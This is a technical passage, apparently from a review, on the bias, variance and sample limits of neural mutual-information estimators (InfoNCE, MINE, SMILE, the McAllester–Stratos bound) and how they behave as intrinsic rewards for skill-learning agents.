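| 16 | 2.773 | 0.348 | 0.020 | 2.093 |
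| 64 | 4.159 | 0.363 | 0.005 | 2.172 |
| Exact mutual information | none | 0.368 | 0 | 2.197 |

At K = 2, the estimate is exactly half the mutual information, because half the time the negative is the same skill as the true candidate, and the position of the true candidate cannot be inferred from the list. The incentive to reach the right cell is also half as large as it should be. With only two skills, no value of K makes the wrong cell more attractive than the right one.

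For a true divergence of 2 bits (1.386 nats), Ryu and colleagues give a maximum InfoNCE value of 1.19 bits at K = 4 and 1.93 bits at K = 64. These maxima don't hold in general. For example, if there are four equally likely skills and the state always identifies the skill, the mutual information is exactly 2 bits, and InfoNCE can reach 1.32 bits at K = 4 and 1.97 bits at K = 64. The K = 4 value is an average over the possible repeats, since each of the three negatives has a one-in-four chance of repeating the true skill.

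The error is in the appendix, where the proof uses Jensen's inequality (the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average) in the wrong direction. The corrected step gives a minimum:

D_K ≥ I(Z;S) − log(1 + χ²/K)

where χ² is the average of p(z|s)/p(z) over true pairs, minus one. For the four skills χ² is 3, and the formula gives 1.19 and 1.93 bits, so the published figures are lower limits in this case. The theorem that InfoNCE's optimum is D_K doesn't depend on the faulty step.

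The corrected formula also shows how large K should be. For N equally likely skills that the state always identifies, χ² is N − 1, so K must be several times N for the shortfall to be small. When N = 50, the mutual information is 3.91 nats. With K = 256, the formula limits the shortfall to 0.175 nats, and the actual optimum is 3.81 nats.

It may still be reasonable for an agent to increase a divergence other than mutual information. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler Divergences* proves a lower bound on mutual information that rises with the ordinary two-way Jensen–Shannon divergence between true and unrelated pairs. An agent that increases this divergence therefore also raises the guaranteed minimum of mutual information, although it may value two behaviours differently than it would under the exact objective.

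### What saturation does to a reward

The average hides what happens to a single reward near the ceiling. Suppose the critic scores the true pair Δ nats above every negative. Then

log R = log K − log[1 + (K − 1) exp(−Δ)]

With K = 256, the reward is zero at Δ = 0, about 1.98 nats at Δ = 2, and 4.55 at Δ = 5. At Δ = 10 it is 5.534, and the ceiling is 5.545, so increasing the separation further can add at most about 0.012 nats. For a small increase in Δ, the reward gained per unit of Δ equals the probability that the network assigns to the negatives, which is 63% at Δ = 5 and about 1% at Δ = 10.

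Whether this saturation is an estimator artifact depends on whether the skills form a finite set or a continuous range. With 50 equally likely labels, the exact reward would also level off, because the exact log-ratio cannot exceed log 50. The exact log-ratio has no such limit when the skills are continuous.

Suppose a skill specifies a compass direction, with every direction equally likely. If the final state narrows the direction down to one degree, the mutual information is log 360, or 5.89 nats. If the agent becomes ten times more precise, the mutual information rises by 2.30 nats to 8.19. With K = 256, InfoNCE's best value rises from 5.12 to 5.50 nats. The agent therefore receives about a sixth of the reward increase that the exact objective would have given, and further precision could add at most another 0.05 nats.

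The form of the critic can impose a lower ceiling. Ryu and colleagues list a common design that turns the two inputs into vectors, compares only the vectors' directions and divides the result by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 0.5, scores lie between −2 and 2, so Δ can't exceed 4. The reward with 256 candidates is then at most 3.81 nats, even if the two inputs determine each other completely.

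Raising K lifts the main ceiling, and this is unusually easy to do for skills. In most uses of InfoNCE, every negative is another image or recording that the network has to process. *Tight Mutual Information Estimation With Contrastive Fenchel-Legendre Optimization* describes contrastive estimators as crucially dependent on computationally demanding large-batch training. But when the designers have fixed the skill prior, the program can draw thousands of negatives without the agent taking any extra steps. The critic in the 2018 paper also reduces computation by encoding each input separately and then multiplying the resulting vectors, so the program encodes the state only once, however many skills it compares with it.

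The required number of candidates still grows exponentially with the information, by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra nat. A ceiling of 10 nats requires about 22,000 candidates, and a ceiling of 20 nats requires about 485 million.

Another way to raise the ceiling is to give the true pair less weight in the denominator. Ryu and colleagues examine a version in which the weight is α instead of the usual 1/K. The ceiling becomes log(1/α), but the result is no longer a lower bound, a weakness DADS shares. As α approaches zero in the two-cell world, with one negative and the exact log-ratios as scores, the average approaches 0.879 nats. That is more than twice the true mutual information and above the maximum possible with two skills.

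### The free offset

InfoNCE compares candidates only within a list, so adding the same number to every score in a list changes nothing. When the program compares skills for a fixed state, that number can differ from one state to another. The best critic is then

f(z,s) = log [p(z|s)/p(z)] + c(s)

where c(s) can be any function of the state. All such critics have the same loss, so training gives no reason to prefer one over another. The function that emerges depends on incidental matters such as the network's starting weights and design.

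Adding c(s) to the critic does not change the full bound, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of R by exp c(s), and the two factors cancel. But an agent rewarded with the raw critic f(z,s) also receives c(s), so it can increase its reward by visiting states where c(s) is high.

Suppose that in the two-cell world the offset is 0 in A's cell and 3 in B's. The raw critic rewards skill A with 0.588 in its own cell and −1.609 + 3 = 1.391 in B's, so skill A moves to B's cell. Skill B earns 3.588 there and stays. Both skills end up in the same cell and the mutual information is zero, although the critic was optimal under its loss. Further training may not fix this, because the loss doesn't depend on the offset.

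If the program compares states for a fixed skill, the undetermined part is a function c(z) of the skill. This is much less harmful because the skill stays the same for the whole episode, so in episodes of fixed length c(z) adds the same total reward whatever the agent does. If episodes can end early, c(z) makes longer episodes worth more or less, as the term −log p(z) does in DIAYN. With a learned prior, c(z) could also make some skills look better than others.

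Ryu and colleagues also consider a game in which the candidates are whole pairs and the program draws both members of every negative pair afresh. In this game, the offset must be the same for all pairs.

| What the program compares | What training leaves open | Effect on the full bound | Effect if the raw critic is the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills, for a fixed state | A function of the state | None | Changes which states the agent prefers |
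| States, for a fixed skill | A function of the skill | None | Changes the value of longer episodes, and the choice of skills if the program learns the prior |
| Freshly drawn pairs | One constant | None | Changes the value of longer episodes |

The offset c(z) cancels only if the program computes the bound with the same kind of comparison it used in training. If it trains the critic by comparing states but computes R by comparing skills, each candidate has a different offset, so c(z) stays in the result. The bound still holds, because the proof allows any critic, but it may be far below the mutual information.

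### Adding an anchor class

InfoNCE-anchor, the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, removes the offset by changing the game. Some lists now contain no true candidate, and the network must also estimate the probability that it is looking at one of these. They call this extra answer the anchor class. Writing r for the exponentiated critic, the probabilities are

- r_i / (ν + Σ r_j) for the answer that candidate i is the true one
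- ν / (ν + Σ r_j) for the answer that none of them is

where ν is a positive constant that sets how often the empty lists occur. A list contains a true candidate with probability K/(K + ν) and none with probability ν/(K + ν). With ν = 0 the method is ordinary InfoNCE. With K = 1 and ν = 1 it becomes a yes-or-no classifier that decides whether a single pair is genuine.

The constant ν fixes the scale of r. Doubling every r leaves the relative probabilities of the candidates unchanged but lowers the probability that the list is empty. The network would then underestimate how often the list is empty, and its loss would rise. Ryu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best r is exactly p(z|s)/p(z), with no offset.

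The two-cell world illustrates this with the yes-or-no version, in which half of all trials present a genuine pair. When the program pairs A's cell with skill A, the correct probability that the pair is genuine is 1.8/(1 + 1.8), or 64%. With an offset of 3, the network would put it at 97%. The anchor version penalises that mistake directly, which ordinary InfoNCE cannot do.

The method needs no extra data. In a batch of B pairs, each state comes with one true skill and B − 1 unrelated ones. Leaving out one unrelated skill gives a list that contains the true skill, and leaving out the true skill gives a list of the same length that contains only unrelated ones.

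The critic now estimates the log-ratio itself, so the program can average it over true pairs to estimate the mutual information without the log K ceiling. Ryu and colleagues tested the method on data with known mutual information of 2 to 10 bits, made from random numbers with bell-curve distributions, images of handwritten digits and numerical encodings of film reviews. They used batches of 64, which limit ordinary InfoNCE to 6 bits. Across the three kinds of data, InfoNCE-anchor came closest to the true values. In a separate test, it did not improve the image features that a network learned.

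A binary classifier, which is the anchor method with K = 1, did about as well on the Gaussian data but worse on the images and text. A large K therefore still helps the critic learn accurate ratios, even though K no longer caps the estimate.

The simple average lacks the guarantee of the full InfoNCE bound because it has no denominator to cancel errors in the scale of r. Training counteracts these errors only in states that the agent visits. When the agent first reaches an unfamiliar state, the error there depends on how the network generalises from the states it has already visited.

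## What does MINE measure, and how noisily?

The anchor method fixes the critic's scale during training. MINE, which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, lets the scores settle at any level and corrects for it afterwards. It averages the exponentiated critic over unrelated pairs to get the normaliser, then subtracts the normaliser's logarithm. This removes InfoNCE's log K ceiling, but the normaliser is very hard to measure when the mutual information is large.

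### The Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ bounds

Write E for the average over true pairs and E₀ for the average over unrelated pairs. MINE uses the Donsker–Varadhan bound:

I(Z;S) ≥ E[f] − log E₀[exp f]

Dividing exp f by its average over unrelated pairs and multiplying by p(z)p(s) gives a probability distribution over pairs. The bound falls below the true mutual information by the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to this one. The gap closes when f equals the log-ratio of the true joint distribution to p(z)p(s), plus any constant, because adding a constant to f changes both terms of the bound equally and the changes cancel.

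The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has no logarithm:

I(Z;S) ≥ E[f] − E₀[exp(f − 1)]

The best critic for NWJ is the log-ratio plus one. In the two-cell world, a critic that gives the exact log-ratios has a Donsker–Varadhan value of 0.368 nats, the true mutual information, but an NWJ value of almost zero. Adding one to every score raises the NWJ value to 0.368 and leaves the Donsker–Varadhan value unchanged. For any fixed critic, the NWJ value is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan value. NWJ has the advantage of containing only plain averages, so a small-batch estimate of its value is correct on average.

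### How MINE trains its critic

MINE repeats four steps.

1. The program takes a batch of true pairs.
2. It shuffles one member of each pair within the batch to make unrelated pairs.
3. It computes the average score of the true pairs, minus the logarithm of the average exponentiated score of the shuffled ones.
4. It adjusts the critic to raise this value.

The gradient in the last step has the normaliser in its denominator. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the normaliser, which biases the gradient. Belghazi and colleagues reduced the bias by using a moving average of the normaliser over past batches, and found that this made MINE work better.

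Poole and colleagues later showed that this corrected gradient is the exact gradient of a different bound:

I(Z;S) ≥ E[f] − E₀[exp f]/a − log a + 1

The bound holds for any positive number a that doesn't depend on the current samples, including a moving average of earlier batches. Setting a = e gives the NWJ bound. MINE therefore trains on one bound and reports the value of another. Poole and colleagues point out that it could report the bound it trains on instead.

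In the 2018 tests, MINE's estimates were almost indistinguishable from the true values for two one-dimensional Gaussian variables. For 20-dimensional variables, they were much more accurate than those from an older nearest-neighbour method. Belghazi and colleagues also proved that MINE is consistent, which means that with a suitable network and enough samples, its estimate gets as close as desired to the true value. *On Mutual Information Neural Estimation for Localization* (2025) notes that the proof relies on a theorem that a good enough network exists, which doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

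### Why the sampled value is not a lower bound

The logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. MINE subtracts this logarithm, so for a fixed critic its estimate is, on average, higher than the true value of the bound. But if the critic is imperfect, the bound itself is lower than the mutual information. Because these two errors have opposite signs, the sampled value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

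In the two-cell world, the exact ratio for an unrelated pair is 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and the true normaliser is 1. If the program samples only two unrelated pairs, their average ratio is 1.8 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 0.2 with probability 1/4. MINE's estimate then averages 0.623 nats instead of the true 0.368. With ten unrelated pairs, it averages about 0.40.

The error is much larger when the normaliser depends on rare pairs. Suppose there are 22,026 equally likely skills and the state always identifies the skill, so the mutual information is 10 nats. An unrelated pair then has a 1 in 22,026 chance of matching. A critic that scores 10 for a match and −5 for anything else has a true Donsker–Varadhan value of 9.99 nats, and almost all of the normaliser comes from the chance matches. But a batch of 256 unrelated pairs has a 98.8% chance of containing no match,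 in which case the estimate is 15 nats. The estimate is 5.5 nats if the batch contains one match and lower if it contains more, so no batch gives an estimate near 10.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, work out how high an estimate of mutual information N samples can justify. An event with probability 1/N fails to appear in N samples at least a quarter of the time. Suppose the true pairs all have the critic's highest possible score, F, and the N unrelated pairs in the sample all score zero. The naive estimate is F. But the sample can't rule out that unrelated pairs score F with probability 1/N, which would make the normaliser at least exp(F)/N and reduce the estimate to at most F − (F − log N), or log N. InfoNCE has a similar ceiling built in, whereas MINE exceeds it because it makes no allowance for high-scoring pairs missing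 from the sample. McAllester and Stratos offer this argument as intuition, then prove a limit for all estimators.

### The variance theorem

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, calculated how noisy the normaliser must be. They assume that the critic already gives the exact ratio p(z,s)/(p(z)p(s)), that this ratio has a finite variance, and that the program draws n independent unrelated pairs. Then

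variance of the sampled normaliser ≥ (exp I − 1) / n

The proof uses the fact that the variance of the ratio over unrelated pairs equals the ratio's average over true pairs, minus one. That average is at least the exponential of the average log-ratio, which is exp I. The inequality applies to NWJ estimates at any sample size. For MINE, which takes a logarithm, Song and Ermon prove it in the limit of large n.

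The table gives the minimum number of unrelated pairs for a standard deviation of 0.1 nats.

| Mutual information (nats) | Minimum number of unrelated pairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 172 |
| 3 | 1,909 |
| 5 | 14,741 |
| 10 | about 2.2 million |

The formula can underestimate the number of pairs needed. In the two-cell world it gives 45, but the variance of the ratio is 0.64, so the program needs 64. In the world with 22,026 skills the formula is exact. An agent may need more pairs than the program, because successive states in an episode resemble each other and so aren't independent samples.

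A less accurate critic can give estimates with lower variance, but its bound is looser. Another option is to average the estimates from many small batches. This works for NWJ, where each batch's estimate is correct on average, but averaging MINE's estimates doesn't remove their upward bias.

These figures conflict with a theorem in the MINE paper, under which the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with M, the largest score the critic can give. McAllester and Stratos found the error in an appendix. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average when the variable has a known range. Belghazi and colleagues used the range of the critic's score, f, but MINE averages exp f. If scores run from −10 to 10, f has a range of 20 and exp f has a range of about 22,000. With the correct range, the required number of samples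 grows exponentially with M. The consistency theorem relies on other results and doesn't specify how many samples are enough.

### Tests where the answer is known

In 2019, Poole and colleagues compared estimators on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussian (bell-curve) variables, raising the correlation between the two variables during training. In a harder version, they mixed the components of one variable and cubed the results, which leaves the mutual information unchanged. The NWJ estimator had high variance and was difficult to tune even on these simple problems. InfoNCE was steady but levelled off at 4.16 nats, the log of the batch size (64 pairs).

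They also tested a family of bounds between the two. The parameter α moves the bound from NWJ at α = 0 to InfoNCE at α = 1, and the ceiling is log(K/α). On the harder task, α = 0.01 worked best, which puts the ceiling at 8.76 nats. No estimator had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large.

An agent needs an accurate gradient more than an accurate value, and Poole and colleagues also measured gradient accuracy. They adjusted an encoder, a network that turns data into a noisy summary, in a case simple enough to calculate the exact gradient. Settings near InfoNCE were the most accurate for small batches and low mutual information, and settings near NWJ were the most accurate for large batches and high mutual information. A noisy but less biased estimator can therefore give a better gradient if the batches are large enough.

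### Clipping the normaliser

Song and Ermon proposed an estimator called SMILE that limits the influence of rare pairs:

SMILE = E[f] − log E₀[clip(exp f)]

The clip limits values to the range from exp(−τ) to exp(τ), where the designers choose τ. The critic is trained separately as a binary classifier.

A variable confined to a range has a variance of at most a quarter of the square of the range's width. With τ = 1 and 256 unrelated pairs, the standard deviation of the clipped normaliser is therefore at most 0.073, however large the mutual information. Without clipping, by the variance theorem, it is at least 9.3 when the mutual information is 10 nats.

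Clipping reduces the variance but can bias the estimate in either direction. With the exact ratios in the 10-nat world, SMILE gives 11.0 nats at τ = 1 and 14.3 at τ = 5, and it returns to 10 only when τ is about 10 or more, so a looser clip can make the bias worse. In Song and Ermon's Gaussian tests, lowering τ always reduced the variance but had mixed effects on the bias. SMILE's variance in these tests was nearly a hundred times lower than NWJ's at a similar bias.

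Clipping also makes the estimate sensitive to constants added to the critic's output. Suppose a critic in the two-cell world outputs the exact log-ratios plus 3. The Donsker–Varadhan value is still 0.368 nats, but SMILE with τ = 1 gives 2.368 nats, more than three times the maximum mutual information possible with two skills. Training the critic as a classifier discourages such constants, whereas training it to maximise SMILE would encourage them.

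### Tests of consistency

Nobody knows the true mutual information for images, so Song and Ermon tested whether estimates obey rules that mutual information must obey. They used handwritten digits and small colour photographs, letting X be an image and Y its top few rows.

If Y contains no rows of the image, the estimate should be zero. The data-processing test relies on the rule that processing a variable can't add information about another. X is two copies of one image, and Y is the top rows of each, with three fewer rows from the second copy. The second copy adds nothing new, so the estimate should be the same as for a single image. The additivity test uses two independent images and the top rows of both, which should double the estimate.

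| Method | No rows visible (should be 0) | Second copy added (ratio should be 1) | Second independent image added (ratio should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | Close to 0 | Close to 1 | Falls towards 1 as more rows are visible |
| MINE | Close to 0 | Poor on digits | Falls towards 1 as more rows are visible |
| SMILE | Close to 0 | Close to 1 | Falls towards 1 as more rows are visible |
| Generative model | Fails | Poor on photographs | Close to 2 |

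The generative model learns the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution of each one, then combines them to estimate mutual information. It did badly when the mutual information was low, while the three critic-based methods did badly when the mutual information was high.

Song and Ermon concluded that increasing these estimates may have little to do with increasing mutual information. The additivity failure is the most worrying one for an agent. If a robot that already controls one object well learned to control a second, independent one, the exact mutual information would double, but a reward with this failure would barely change. But the tests used fixed sets of images, and no agent was learning from the estimates.

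### A reward for moving objects

MUSIC, a method from Zhao and colleagues, uses MINE to reward a robot arm for the mutual information between gripper and object positions. It trains the critic on whole trajectories and makes unrelated pairs by shuffling the gripper positions among the time steps of one trajectory.

For each reward, the program applies the same formula to two adjacent states, with the object at o₁ and o₂ and the gripper at g₁ and g₂. When the shuffle swaps the gripper positions, the raw reward is

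½[f(o₁,g₁) + f(o₂,g₂)] − log ½[exp f(o₁,g₂) + exp f(o₂,g₁)]

The program multiplies this value by 5,000 and then clips the result to between 0 and 1, so a raw value of 0.0002 nats gives the full reward.

If the object stays still, o₁ and o₂ are the same, so swapping the gripper positions changes nothing. The raw reward is then zero or negative whatever the critic has learned, and clipping makes it zero. The same is true if only the object moves. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' plot of the reward as the arm lifted a cube. The reward was close to zero before contact and while the gripper held the cube still, and it peaked during the quick lift.

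The formula also gives a higher reward for faster movement. When the movements are small and the critic is smooth, halving both movements cuts the raw reward to about a quarter. The exact mutual information between the two positions doesn't depend on how fast they change, so this effect is an artifact of the estimator, although the clip limits it.

The average reward per step does not always rise and fall with the estimate for the whole trajectory, although Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that it does. Reordering a trajectory's states leaves the whole-trajectory estimate unchanged but changes which states are adjacent, and therefore the rewards.

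How the program shuffles also affects the behaviour. Suppose the object starts in a different place each episode and the gripper hovers above it. Across episodes, each position predicts the other, so shuffling between episodes would produce a high estimate. Shuffling within one episode gives an estimate of zero, because the object never moves. The agent therefore needs to move the object because the program shuffles within a trajectory. In a related experiment, an arm rewarded for keeping its gripper close to the object approached it but barely touched it.

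Besides picking up the object, the arm learned in other environments to push it around a table and slide it in different directions. A simulated car learned to reach a ball. When there were two balls, it reached both and sometimes used one to hit the other. An arm trained with DIAYN rarely learned to lift the object and mostly pushed or flicked it.

Two results suggest that these successes didn't depend on how accurately MINE measured mutual information. Zhao and colleagues replaced MINE with a variational estimator based on the Barber–Agakov approach, and added a task reward to both versions. The success rates were nearly identical: 94.8% with MINE and 94.9% with the variational estimator for pushing, and 50.4% and 49.2% for picking up and placing. They also used a critic trained in the pick-and-place environment to reward agents learning to push and slide. It still sped up learning, although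 those agents did better with critics trained on their own tasks.

The estimated mutual information between gripper and object position rose from 0.003 to 0.164 nats during training. At such low values, the variance theorem requires few samples. MUSIC departs from mutual information mainly because of its two-state reward and how that reward is scaled, and much less because of the exponential growth in noise.

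### How MINE can overpay an agent

MINE lacks the protection that a normalised discriminator gives, and two common shortcuts can make it pay too much.

Scoring the critic on the batch it has just learned from can inflate the estimate. Suppose the batch holds 64 pairs of unrelated continuous values, whose mutual information is zero. A large network can memorise these pairs, giving each a score of c and every other pair a score of −c. About 37% of random shuffles leave no pair intact, and the estimate is then 2c, which grows without limit as c rises. If one pair stays intact, the estimate is about log 64, or 4.2 nats, when c is large. On fresh pairs the same critic gives zero. An agent rewarded with the inflated value learns to repeat whatever it happened to do in that batch. Poole and colleagues used unlimited fresh data, so their experiments don't measure this problem.

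The other shortcut is to use an old normaliser. Suppose both skills in the two-cell world end every episode in a new room, where the untrained critic gives either skill a score of 3. The mutual information is then zero. A program that uses f − log a as the reward, with a normaliser of one left over from earlier batches, gives each skill 3 nats. An up-to-date normaliser would reduce the reward to zero. The full bound with the old value of a would give 3 − 20.1 + 1, or −16.1 nats, a valid but very loose lower bound. The excess reward comes from leaving out the term E₀[exp f]/a.

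Even a fresh normaliser adds noise. In the 10-nat world, a chance match in the batch lowers the estimate from 15 nats to 5.5. If all pairs in the batch share one normaliser, their ranking stays the same, but rewards from different batches are no longer comparable. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that using the raw critic avoids this noise but leaves an unknown constant.

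Belikov also describes a less obvious mistake, which is to shuffle next states across the whole batch. Empowerment is measured from a given state, but with this shuffling the critic measures how well the current state and action together predict the next state. If a conveyor belt carried an agent through 100 cells, each equally often, regardless of the agent's actions, the estimate could still reach log 100, or 4.61 nats.

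Belikov argues that an agent with this reward may settle in a few predictable states, because the overall variety of next states is the same for every example in a batch. He reports no experiment, and the argument doesn't hold for a perfect critic, because the exact log-ratio includes −log p(s′), which gives a higher reward for rarely visited states. A real critic may not have learned that term where data are scarce.

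*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reverses the objective. It trains a contrastive critic on the agent's current state and action and the states that follow, and gives a high reward where the critic finds little connection between them. Training the critic maximises a lower bound on their mutual information, while the policy would minimise that mutual information if the critic were perfect. The agent therefore benefits when the critic underestimates, because any dependence the critic misses looks like successful exploration.

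## How much mutual information can data certify?

InfoNCE estimates cannot exceed log K, and MINE needs enormous batches when the mutual information is large. McAllester and Stratos proved that no estimator can avoid both problems if its result has to come with a guarantee. Their theorem, which they first circulated in 2018, concerns high-confidence lower bounds. Such a bound is computed from samples and is below the true mutual information with a stated high probability, so it certifies that the mutual information is at least that large.

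Let B be any rule that turns N independent samples of (X,Y) into a number. Suppose that, for every possible distribution of (X,Y), this number is no larger than the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then, for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the following holds with probability at least 0.96:

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rule may use any network and unlimited computing time. McAllester and Stratos call it distribution-free, because its guarantee has to hold for every distribution. The theorem can't promise the cap with certainty, since the rule may be wrong 1% of the time. A rule that printed "one trillion" in one run out of 200 could still keep its guarantee.

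| Independent samples | Largest bound the theorem allows (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14.2 |
| 10,000 | 23.4 |
| 1 million | 32.6 |
| 1 billion | 46.4 |
| about 4 × 10^20 | 100 |

With ten times as much data, the cap on how much mutual information can be certified rises by only 4.6 nats. The cap is the same whether the true value is 50 nats or infinite.

### The proof for KL divergence

A related theorem about KL divergence has a simpler proof. Suppose a program is given a distribution p exactly but only N samples from another distribution, q. Suppose it also computes a lower bound on KL(p‖q) that is wrong with probability at most δ, whatever p and q are. For any q and any N of at least 2, this bound is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The proof compares q with a decoy distribution.

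1. Define the decoy as q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.
2. The decoy gives every value at least 1/N of the probability that p gives it. The ratio p/q̃ therefore never exceeds N, and KL(p‖q̃) is at most ln N.
3. The guarantee covers the decoy too. On samples from q̃, the bound can exceed ln N with probability at most δ.
4. One way to sample from q̃ is to toss a coin that lands heads with probability 1/N, then draw from p after heads and from q after tails. All N tosses land tails with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4.
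5. When every toss lands tails, the samples are exactly what q would have produced. If the bound exceeded ln N on samples from q more than 4δ of the time, it would exceed ln N on samples from the decoy more than δ of the time. Step 3 rules that out.

With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.01, the bound is at most 9.2 nats with probability at least 96%.

The ln N limit applies to methods whose guarantee covers any two distributions, such as a bound based on the Donsker–Varadhan formula alone. It may not apply to a method designed only for mutual information, even though mutual information is itself a KL divergence. The decoy in this case would be the product of the marginals (the separate distributions of the two variables) with a little of the joint distribution mixed in. That mixture is no longer a product, so a method designed only for mutual information need not handle it. McAllester and Stratos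 themselves call the direct application to mutual information "arguably awkward", because the program would have to have access to the joint distribution but not to its marginals. Ryu and colleagues nevertheless quote the ln N limit for mutual information, and Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, likewise conclude that certifying I nats takes exp(I) samples.

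### From entropy to mutual information

McAllester and Stratos derive their result about mutual information from one about entropy. For discrete variables, I(X;Y) is at most H(X), so a lower bound on the mutual information is also a lower bound on the entropy. The result extends to continuous variables because their mutual information is the supremum of the values obtained by sorting both variables into bins.

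The decoy for entropy keeps the kN² most likely values of X and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN² values, where k sets the confidence level. The decoy has 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²). A set of N samples rarely contains the same unlikely value twice. When it doesn't, the counts (how many values appeared once, twice and so on) follow the same distribution for the decoy and the original.

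A rule that uses only these counts therefore gives at most ln(2kN²), with probability at least 1 − δ − 1.01/k. Setting δ = 0.01 and k = 34 gives a cap of 2 ln N + 4.22 with probability at least 0.96. The constant 4.22 is slightly better than the published 5.

The theorem about mutual information, however, covers any function of the pairs, not just functions of the counts. McAllester and Stratos go from functions of the counts to the general case in a single sentence. A different decoy, which isn't in their paper, supplies the missing step. In this decoy, every sample is a random entry from a list of N² pairs drawn from the real distribution, so the mutual information is at most ln N², or 2 ln N. More than half the time, N draws from the list include no entry twice, and they are then indistinguishable from N fresh samples of the real distribution. A rule that returns more than 2 ln N at most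 1% of the time on the decoy can therefore do so at most 2% of the time on the real distribution.

### What the theorem leaves open

An estimate without a guarantee can be far above the cap and still be correct. Ryu and colleagues correctly argue that the theorem does not apply to estimators such as InfoNCE-anchor, which learn the log-ratio and average it directly, but this is only because they come with no guarantee. Subtracting a margin large enough to turn the average into a 99% lower bound for every distribution would make the cap apply again.

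A guarantee can also be stronger if it only has to hold for some distributions. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) assumes that both variables have a known, finite number of possible values, and gives a formula for the number of samples needed to estimate the mutual information to within a chosen margin of error. For the two-cell world, a margin of 0.1 nats at 99% confidence requires about 145,000 episodes. The formula allows for the worst case, and the paper then tightens the interval using the observed frequencies.

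*Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that estimating mutual information accurately takes about S²/ln S samples when both variables have S possible values. Inserting the observed frequencies into the definition takes about S². For S = 100, that is about 2,200 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. These results are consistent with the cap, because mutual information can't exceed 4.61 nats when the variables have 100 values.

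Optimising mutual information doesn't necessarily require its value. In episodes of fixed length, for example, adding 50 nats to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Brekelmans, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds*, point out that a program can maximise the Barber–Agakov bound without the marginal needed to evaluate it. For a fixed dataset, the entropy of that marginal is a constant. But an agent's policy changes which states it visits, so if the missing term is the entropy of those states, it changes during training and the program can't ignore it.

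High mutual information can also harm the features a network learns, even when no one needs to certify its value. Ozair and colleagues trained networks with InfoNCE on pairs of images of handwritten characters. Each character in the second image was the letter that follows the matching character in the first. Adding characters from more alphabets raised the mutual information, while the number of training pairs stayed at 50,000. They then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the characters from the learned features. Performance was nearly perfect with one or two characters and fell sharply with three, when the mutual information reached 11.8 nats.

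Ozair and colleagues attribute the fall to the sampling limit, since exp(11.8) is larger than 50,000. But the theorem for mutual information allows that many samples to certify up to 26.6 nats, so the sampling limit can't explain the fall by itself. Larger batches improved InfoNCE's results, which suggests that the log K ceiling was at least partly responsible. The networks' design also mattered, as did the training objective, since a Wasserstein-based alternative declined more gradually on the same data.

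### Subtracting one entropy from another

McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator that gives up the guarantee. Their difference-of-entropies estimator trains two models, one that predicts X on its own and one that predicts X from Y. The estimate is the first model's average loss minus the second's:

estimate = E[−ln q(x)] − E[−ln q(x|y)]

Each average loss is a cross-entropy, which is never lower than the entropy it approximates. Cross-entropy is also easy to estimate. If no single loss can exceed 100 nats, 10,000 fresh samples are enough to estimate the average loss to within 1.63 nats at 99% confidence.

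An upper bound on entropy is much easier to obtain than a lower bound, because one good predictor is enough to establish an upper bound, while a lower bound requires showing that no predictor can do better. McAllester and Stratos compare a lower bound on entropy to a proof that superintelligence does not exist.

The subtraction removes the guarantee. With unlimited data, the estimate equals

I(X;Y) + KL(p(x) ‖ q(x)) − E[KL(p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y))]

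As with DADS, the estimate can therefore be too high or too low. An agent rewarded with it could increase its reward by reaching states that the first model predicts badly but the second predicts well.

McAllester and Stratos compared estimators on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian variables. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 128 pairs.

| True mutual information (nats) | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies (Gaussian models) |
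|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

These are best-case results, because McAllester and Stratos tuned every method's settings to bring its final estimate as close as possible to the known answer. The Gaussian models also belonged to the correct family of distributions. Logistic models, which come from a different family, did about as well, estimating 104.16 nats in the hardest case. Over the whole training run, each estimator used 384,000 pairs, from which no distribution-free rule could certify more than 30.7 nats. The estimate of 104 nats was nearly right, but nobody could have confirmed that from the samples alone.

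The estimator also gave a large value for pairs of related news articles, 120 bits (83 nats), while the cap for the 68,348 training pairs is 27.3 nats. On shuffled articles, which should have no mutual information, the estimate was −2.4 bits. This is reassuringly close to zero, but true mutual information can't be negative, and an error of the same size could as easily be positive.

### A known skill prior lifts the limit

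The cap has no practical effect on an agent with 64 skills. The mutual information between skill and state is at most ln 64, or 4.16 nats, and the theorem allows certificates above that from as few as 50 samples. A known skill prior also makes good certificates possible with many more skills, because the average reward from a normalised discriminator is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the program only has to measure that average accurately.

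Brekelmans and colleagues state that, in general, the exponential sample requirement applies to estimators that don't have a formula for either marginal. They mention simulators as a natural case where one marginal is known, because a researcher chooses the distribution of the inputs but can't write down the probability of each output. The same is true of skill learning, where the researcher chooses the distribution of skills.

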